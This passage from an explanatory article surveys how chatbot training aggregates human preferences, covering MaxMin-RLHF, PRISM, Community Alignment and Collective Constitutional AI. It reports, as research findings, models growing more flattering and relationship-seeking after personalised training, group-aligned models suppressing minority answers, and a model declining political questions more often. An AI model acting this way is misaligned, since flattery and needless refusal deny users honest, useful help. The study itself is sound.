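Suppose β is again 5 and raters compare A or B with C at least 300 times for every time they compare A with B. Both A and B nearly always lose to C, but B beats C slightly more often than A does (3.6 percent of the time versus 3.2 percent) because a few raters like B very much. B therefore gets a higher reward than A. This would be harmless if the chatbot could give answer C. But if the original language model almost never produces C, and the penalty keeps it that way, training moves the chatbot towards B. Its users then get about a sixth of the benefit they would have got from A.

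In this case the 3 percent prevail over the 97 percent, so pooling can overrule a majority as well as a minority. Which group is overruled may depend on an answer that the chatbot never gives.

Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, reaches the limit in the table exactly. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture would beat in head-to-head comparisons, instead of using a single score. This gives the best guarantee for average utility but doesn't guarantee minorities a share. Given X, Y and Z, the method always chooses X if the chatbot is free to give any answer, because X beats each of the others by 60 to 40.

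Actual losses may be much smaller than the worst case. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) tested Nash learning on people's ratings of four coffees. The average distortion for the group it served worst was 1.28, which fell to 1.08 when groups could get different answers. But choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among the possible answers to a moral question.

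The assumptions are also doubtful for moral questions. Restricting everyone's utilities to the range from 0 to 1 makes different people's gains comparable, which their choices alone cannot do. A shared β assumes that no group answers more carelessly than another. If one did, its ratings would reveal less about what it wanted, and the limits would no longer apply as stated.

### The moral weights that models display

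Researchers can study a trained language model's moral weights by asking it the same questions they ask people. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) compared the answers of 19 models with the 40 million human choices from the Moral Machine. The researchers varied the dilemmas systematically and presented them in more than 100 languages. Most models did not match human preferences closely. Their agreement with people was about the same in widely used languages as in languages with little training text.

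A model can match people's answers equally poorly in every language, so equal agreement across languages doesn't mean that the models represent every culture well. The results also may not apply to the many models released since 2024.

Poor agreement is not necessarily a fault either. In the Moral Machine's dilemmas, people favoured women, fit people and those of higher status, but when Bigman and Gray's surveys offered equal treatment as an option, most people wanted a car to ignore these attributes. A model that ignored them would match the survey answers better, even though it would match the Moral Machine choices less well.

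In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues found that recent language models have coherent value systems that increasingly fit the axioms of utility theory. Smart and colleagues doubt that this is surprising, because developers train the models using the same theory. Coherence makes a model's moral weights easier to estimate, but a model can be coherent even if its raters were split 60 to 40, because training on one reward pushes it towards a single set of priorities.

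### Whether preferences record values

Smart and colleagues also object to using preferences at all. Of the papers they reviewed, 79 percent neither defined nor described values, and 82 percent used preferences as a proxy for them. They argue that this reduces complex, culturally specific ideas to choices between two options. It also treats values as fixed, individual and measurable on one scale, although people form them together and revise them. They add that in many comparisons in the training data, raters have to pick the less absurd of two unrealistic answers.

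If raters are asked only which answer is better, their ratings don't show whether they chose the answer they liked or the one they thought was right. A rater might enjoy a flattering answer while believing that a chatbot should be honest, just as a person who keeps an inconvenient promise may prefer to break it but think that would be wrong. Similarly, two people in the kidney interviews chose the same patient for different reasons, which their choices alone didn't show.

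The review's percentages are limited evidence about the field as a whole. The researchers collected papers that cited at least one of four well-known works. Three of those works are about learning from human feedback, so the sample was bound to contain many papers that use preferences. The reviewers also agreed only moderately on several questions, though they agreed 86 percent of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles.

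Defenders of ratings can reply that a utility function only has to summarise people's judgements. It doesn't have to describe what they enjoy or assume that they are selfish, and developers can ask for moral judgements directly. Hollender and Kraiczy describe training in which raters judge answers against explicit principles such as honesty. A rater who likes a flattering answer can still mark it as less honest. Developers who avoid using preferences still have to decide what the chatbot will say when people's values conflict, so they can't avoid aggregation either.

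This reply is convincing against the claim that ratings can only record what raters like, but less so about how and why people come to hold their values. Written principles can tell raters what to judge, but someone has to choose the principles. If they cover honesty and harm but not reverence, a rater who finds an answer blasphemous can only call it harmful, and other raters may outvote them on what counts as harm.

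## Training methods that represent groups separately

Developers can fit a separate reward model to each group of raters with similar preferences, instead of pooling everyone's ratings. They still have to decide how one chatbot should serve several groups. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proposed that training should always favour whichever group the chatbot currently serves worst. Other researchers have collected ratings that reveal more disagreement, trained a chatbot on principles that opposing groups accept, or given each user a different model.

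### Finding groups from ratings

Raters don't usually report which moral group they belong to, so Chakraborty and colleagues infer the groups from their choices:

1. The researchers choose a number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. A computer assigns each rater to the reward model that makes that person's choices most probable.
3. It refits each reward model to the choices of its own raters, then returns to step 2 until the assignments settle.
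4. During the chatbot's training, it repeatedly calculates the average reward for each group and adjusts the chatbot to raise the lowest one.

Suppose a rater makes three choices. The first reward model assigns those choices probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the second assigns them 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5. The product is higher under the first model (0.50 versus 0.12), so the rater joins the first group.

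The fourth step keeps the usual penalty for departing from the original language model, so training maximises

lowest average reward of any group − λ × departure from the original model

These groups need not match any demographic category, as with the mixture model that Carroll and colleagues fitted. But if the researchers specify two groups and the population contains a third, smaller one, the method places the smaller group's members in one of the other two and pools their choices with those of the other members.

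### What one reward model cannot do

Chakraborty and colleagues also proved what they call an impossibility result for training with a single reward. Suppose 80 percent of raters choose an answer 30 percent of the time, and the other 20 percent choose it 90 percent of the time. The pooled fit predicts 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 90 = 42 percent, which is 12 percentage points too high for the majority and 48 too low for the minority.

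With two groups, each group's error equals the difference between them multiplied by the other group's share. The theorem starts from a bound of the same form:

distance between the pooled reward weights and a group's own ≥ ε × (1 − the group's share) / 4D

Here D is a limit on the size of the answers' features. With two groups, ε is the difference between their choice probabilities. A second bound shows that the trained chatbot also falls further short for smaller or more unusual groups.

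The theorem compares the shared chatbot with one trained for a single group. If two groups want different answers, no shared chatbot can serve both as well as separate ones would, however many reward models the developers fit. The theorem therefore shows the loss from sharing a chatbot, and MaxMin-RLHF changes which groups bear that loss.

### Results with simulated raters

The first experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews. In the training data, 80 percent of the choices favoured positive reviews and 20 percent favoured short ones. The model wrote long, positive reviews when trained with a single reward, and short, positive ones when trained with MaxMin-RLHF. This was an easy case because the majority didn't care about length and the minority didn't care about tone, so a short, positive review satisfied both groups.

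A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 simulated the raters. When the two groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted 67 percent of one group's choices and 70 percent of the other's. When one group was ten times as large, the figures were 72 percent for the majority and 42 percent for the minority, which is worse than chance.

The researchers then trained chatbots and had GPT-4 compare the chatbots' answers with the original model's, according to each group's preferences. The table averages the results for three pairs of groups.

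| Training | Wins by the majority's standard | Wins by the minority's standard |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Single reward, 2 to 1 | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| Single reward, 6 to 1 | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Single reward, 10 to 1 | 55.0% | 45.4% |

The minority does much better under MaxMin-RLHF than under a single reward fitted to lopsided data, and the majority loses nothing. But each win rate comes from only 50 prompts, so it has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The 60 simulated raters used for the separate reward models were also split equally between the two groups, so the fairest comparison is with the second row. There the minority's gain is about 4 points, which could be due to chance.

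Smaller minorities are harder to help. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) repeated the comparison of positive and concise reviews with minorities of different sizes. MaxMin-RLHF brought the two groups close to parity only once the minority reached about 20 percent. The paper's alternative method learns what the groups have in common from everyone's ratings and only the differences from each group's own, which resembles partial pooling. *MPO* (2025) also notes that training can become unstable when goals compete, and that several reward models take more resources than one.

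More recent work offers stronger evidence that averaging preferences disadvantages minority groups than that any particular method fixes the problem. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) reports that averaging while the reward model is learning is enough to cause this disadvantage. The study used controlled data and fixed groups, and left tests on the ratings companies actually use to future work.

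### When a tiny group decides

Raising the lowest reward can be very expensive for everyone else. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot that can give one of two answers:

| Answer | Worth to each of 990 people | Worth to each of 10 people | Lowest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 892 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 299 |

Without the penalty, MaxMin-RLHF chooses B. The ten people gain a total of 1 unit, and the other 990 lose a total of 594. It would choose B even if the small group had only one member. Some people would accept such a trade if the ten were in serious danger and the rest only faced an inconvenience, but ratings of chatbot answers don't show whether that is the case.

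Ratings don't show which group is worst off, because only differences between rewards affect the predicted choices. If we subtract 1 from the majority's rewards in the table, they become −0.1 for A and −0.7 for B, but nobody's preferences change. The majority is now the worst-off group under either answer, so the method chooses A.

Developers could instead compare how much reward each group loses relative to its favourite answer. With A, the majority loses nothing and the minority loses 0.1. With B, the majority loses 0.6 and the minority loses nothing. Minimising the largest loss selects A, and adding a constant to either group's rewards doesn't change that. The scale of each group's rewards would still matter, and it depends partly on how consistently the group answers.

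Another option is to give each group influence in proportion to its size. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) presents a method that infers which group sizes are compatible with the pairwise choices and trains the chatbot to match them. In the example, the chatbot would give answer A about 99 percent of the time and B about 1 percent, much as randomized dictatorship would. A setting in the method moves the chatbot towards the answer that beats every other in head-to-head votes. Developers would have to decide how much proportionality to give up for a more predictable chatbot.

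### Ratings linked to the people who gave them

All of these methods need ratings that show who disagrees with whom. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains such ratings, collected in late 2023 from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. They included samples from Britain and the United States that roughly matched the census. Each participant described their background and values, then held up to six conversations with language models. Two could be about anything, two were meant to be about the participant's values, and two about something controversial.

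Up to four models, drawn from a pool of 21, answered each opening message. Participants rated every answer with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", so the data record how much better one answer seemed than another. But people may use the slider differently, which makes it hard to compare ratings between them.

Participants mostly agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful. They disagreed widely about whether it should reflect their own values, rating the importance of this at 54 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 26. People also disagreed when they had asked the same thing, as when seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists.

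Kirk and colleagues then simulated what happens when a small panel picks one model for everybody. On average, the US population rated the models chosen by panels of 100 white Americans higher than those chosen by representative panels of 100. But non-white people were worse off with the white panels' choices. Because they were a minority of the population, the average did not show this.

No panel could have satisfied most people. In the US sample, even the most popular model had a 45 percent chance of being someone's first choice out of the four they saw.

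PRISM is limited for this purpose because all of its participants spoke English and worked on the same survey platform, and the median participant made only 19 comparisons. The models were from 2023, so their rankings are now mainly of historical interest.

### Answers that are too alike

Collecting ratings from a wider range of people helps only if the answers they see differ in ways they care about. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some users would like an answer that refers to their faith, and others would like a secular one. If every answer is secular, raters can't express a preference for one that refers to their faith.

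To find out how common the problem is, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four answers to each. Most sets of four contained a balanced answer and two that leaned in opposite directions on one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One dimension runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression.

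People's choices varied widely in every country. Zhang and colleagues then had 21 language models answer the same requests. In English, nearly all the models' scores were on the secular and self-expressive side. The researchers counted a person as represented if the person's scores were at least as secular and self-expressive as the lowest model scores, and only 41 percent of people were.

Some of the contrast comes from the method. Each person's score is based on about seven choices per dimension and each model's on about three times as many, so the human scores vary more by chance. This extra variation doesn't explain why so many models lean in the same direction.

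Developers usually generate each answer for raters independently, which often leaves out less common values. In one study, sets of four such answers included at least one traditional answer only 15 percent of the time, and at least one that emphasised security 30 percent of the time. When the researchers instead asked a single model to write four answers representing diverse values, these figures rose to 60 and 53 percent.

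They also tested whether models could learn a chosen value from each kind of data. Models fine-tuned on independently generated answers beat the original model only about half the time, even when the answers came from 21 different models. Models fine-tuned on the deliberately varied answers beat it about 70 to 90 percent of the time. Because a language model supplied the ratings and judged the results, the test shows that varied answers make values easier to learn, but it doesn't measure how accurately the models would learn real people's values.

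Zhang and colleagues used the same technique to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. The median participant made 67 comparisons, and about two thirds of all comparisons were in languages other than English. At least ten people rated the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where people disagree about the same answers. But ten raters are too few to show what small minorities think of a particular answer.

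More varied answers also change what a single reward model learns, because the model's ranking of answers, like a Borda count, depends on which other answers raters see. The new data would help minorities most if developers also stopped pooling the ratings.

### Principles that opposed groups accept

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) looked for agreement between groups before any training. The project, by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, built on Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model compares answers using a written list of principles, or constitution. A typical principle is "Choose the response that is most respectful."

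The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults to represent the population by age, gender, income and region. They excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI and couldn't balance the sample by race. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements, and the researchers kept 275 after removing duplicates and irrelevant or offensive ones.

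Software then divided the participants by their voting patterns into two groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers ranked the statements by a measure called group-aware consensus:

group-aware consensus = share of group 1 that agrees × share of group 2 that agrees

With more groups, the formula multiplies all their shares. A score of 1 means everyone agrees, and 0 means at least one group has nobody who agrees. The example below assumes groups of 65 and 35 percent.

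| Statement | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | Everyone | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 40% | 76% | 0.38 |
| Second | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.56 |
| Third | 20% | 95% | 46% | 0.19 |
| Fourth | 90% | 85% | 88% | 0.77 |

The second statement scores higher than the first, although slightly fewer people support it. In the experiment, a statement needed a score of about 0.723 to enter the constitution, so only the fourth would have qualified. The researchers chose that cut-off to give the public constitution as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's own, which had 95.

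Two of the statements that failed for lack of support across the groups were opposites. Under one, the AI would put the common good before individual preferences. Under the other, it would put personal responsibility and liberty before collective welfare. The constitution includes neither, so the chatbot has no agreed rule for the question that divided people.

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model with the public constitution did about as well as the other at mathematics and general knowledge. It showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability, which the public constitution specifically mentions. Raters found little difference between the models in helpfulness or harmlessness.

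On political questions, the model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to the opinions of every group, from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think the public's demand for impartiality made the model decline to answer more often. Declining to answer avoids favouring the majority but also leaves the minority's view unexpressed.

### A veto for some minorities

Under group-aware consensus, the smaller group can block a statement even if everyone in the larger group supports it. The statement fails when more than about 28 percent of the smaller group don't agree, which in the example is about 10 percent of the whole population.

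The smaller group can't use this veto to get its own principle adopted, as the third statement shows. If the group blocks a principle, the chatbot's behaviour depends on its other training, which the group may not like any better.

Minorities that the software doesn't identify as groups have less protection. A minority spread evenly across the two groups needs about 15 percent of the population to block a statement that everyone else supports. A united 5 percent couldn't block it, because the statement would still score 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90. If the software treated the same 5 percent as a third group, they could block any statement by themselves. A minority's power to block statements therefore depends on the number of groups. *Community by Design* (2025) describes the formula as "largely ad hoc".

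*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) raises the objection that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. That is true for minorities within each group, whose objections can fail, but less accurate for the two groups themselves, since even unanimous support in the larger one isn't enough.

People may also agree with a statement only because it is vague. Nearly everyone can support a "fair" chatbot while disagreeing about what is fair. But *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) examined four Polis discussions and found that ambiguous statements were not significantly better than clear ones at winning support from both sides. Vagueness may still hide disagreement in a particular constitution, but it doesn't seem to reliably create consensus.

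Some related methods use the lowest level of agreement in any group instead of the product. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) points out that this ignores the groups' sizes and lets the least agreeable group determine the result, much as in MaxMin-RLHF. The paper proposes a formula with adjustable settings for how much a group's size and level of agreement matter, but leaves open which settings are right.

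A minority that wants its own principles adopted needs a different kind of guarantee. According to *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022), a list of the most popular statements can leave out 49 percent of participants entirely if the other 51 percent all support a different set. It proposes a standard called justified representation. For a list of 75 statements, any group of at least 1/75 of the participants who all support the same statement must include someone who supports at least one statement on the list. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) proves that such a guarantee can be met with little sacrifice when people fall into a few groups whose members largely agree.

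This guarantee is weaker than it sounds for a constitution, because someone who supports a principle against threatening users counts as represented even if the list contains nothing about the issues on which they differ from the majority. Designers could apply the guarantee only to disputed statements, but the constitution might then contain both the principle that prioritizes the common good and the one that prioritizes liberty. Huang and colleagues left trade-offs between principles to the model, so the model would have to resolve a dispute that the vote left unsettled.

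### A model for each group or user

If people don't have to share a chatbot, developers can avoid many of these conflicts by training a version for each group or a personalised one for each user. A personalised chatbot can follow a view that one person in a thousand holds, because nobody else has to accept its answers.

Training a separate version of a model for each group can still suppress minority views within the group. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) adapted four openly available models, each with fewer than 10 billion parameters, to the opinions of particular groups. For each question, the training data treated the group's most popular answer as correct and every other answer as wrong. If 55 percent of a group chose one answer and 45 percent chose another, the model learned to reject the second. The same amount of training also improved the match between the model's answers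 and the group's opinions more for some groups than for others.

An overall average can hide such failures. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two groups of equal size, where 80 percent of the first and 20 percent of the second prefer a certain answer. A model that predicts the reverse is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group, yet its prediction for the whole population is right. Of the 29 studies they could classify by aim and population, four tested whether a model covers the range of views that people hold. All four measured that range across a whole population rather than within a subgroup.

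Personalisation avoids this but needs reward models that can predict what an individual wants. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that current reward models still do this poorly and that larger ones aren't necessarily better. On questions about society and culture, a 7-billion-parameter version of the InternLM2 reward model scored 75 percent, while a 20-billion-parameter version scored 67 percent.

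People seem to like the results of training on individual ratings. In *PRISM-X* (2026), participants who didn't know which model they were using consistently preferred those fine-tuned on the PRISM data. But the training also made the models more inclined to flatter users and seek a relationship with them. A chatbot that always agrees with a dissenter protects that person's view from the majority, but it doesn't raise good objections to it.

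*Personalisation within bounds* (2023) proposes three levels of rules for personalised models. National or international authorities would set limits that nobody could change, companies could add their own, and users would adjust the chatbot within both. This would prevent a user from turning off a ban on helping with violence, but it again raises the question of whose values determine the limits. If a majority considers a minority's religious teaching harmful and bans it in the shared limits, members of that minority can't restore it in their own settings.

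Personalisation also doesn't help when one decision affects everyone. If a driverless car can spare either its passengers or the pedestrians, giving each group its own settings won't let it spare both. Similarly, two patients can't receive the same kidney. Even a chatbot's answer can affect a whole group. If a hospital asks a chatbot to draft its rule for allocating organs, each patient might prefer a different draft, but the hospital can adopt only one.
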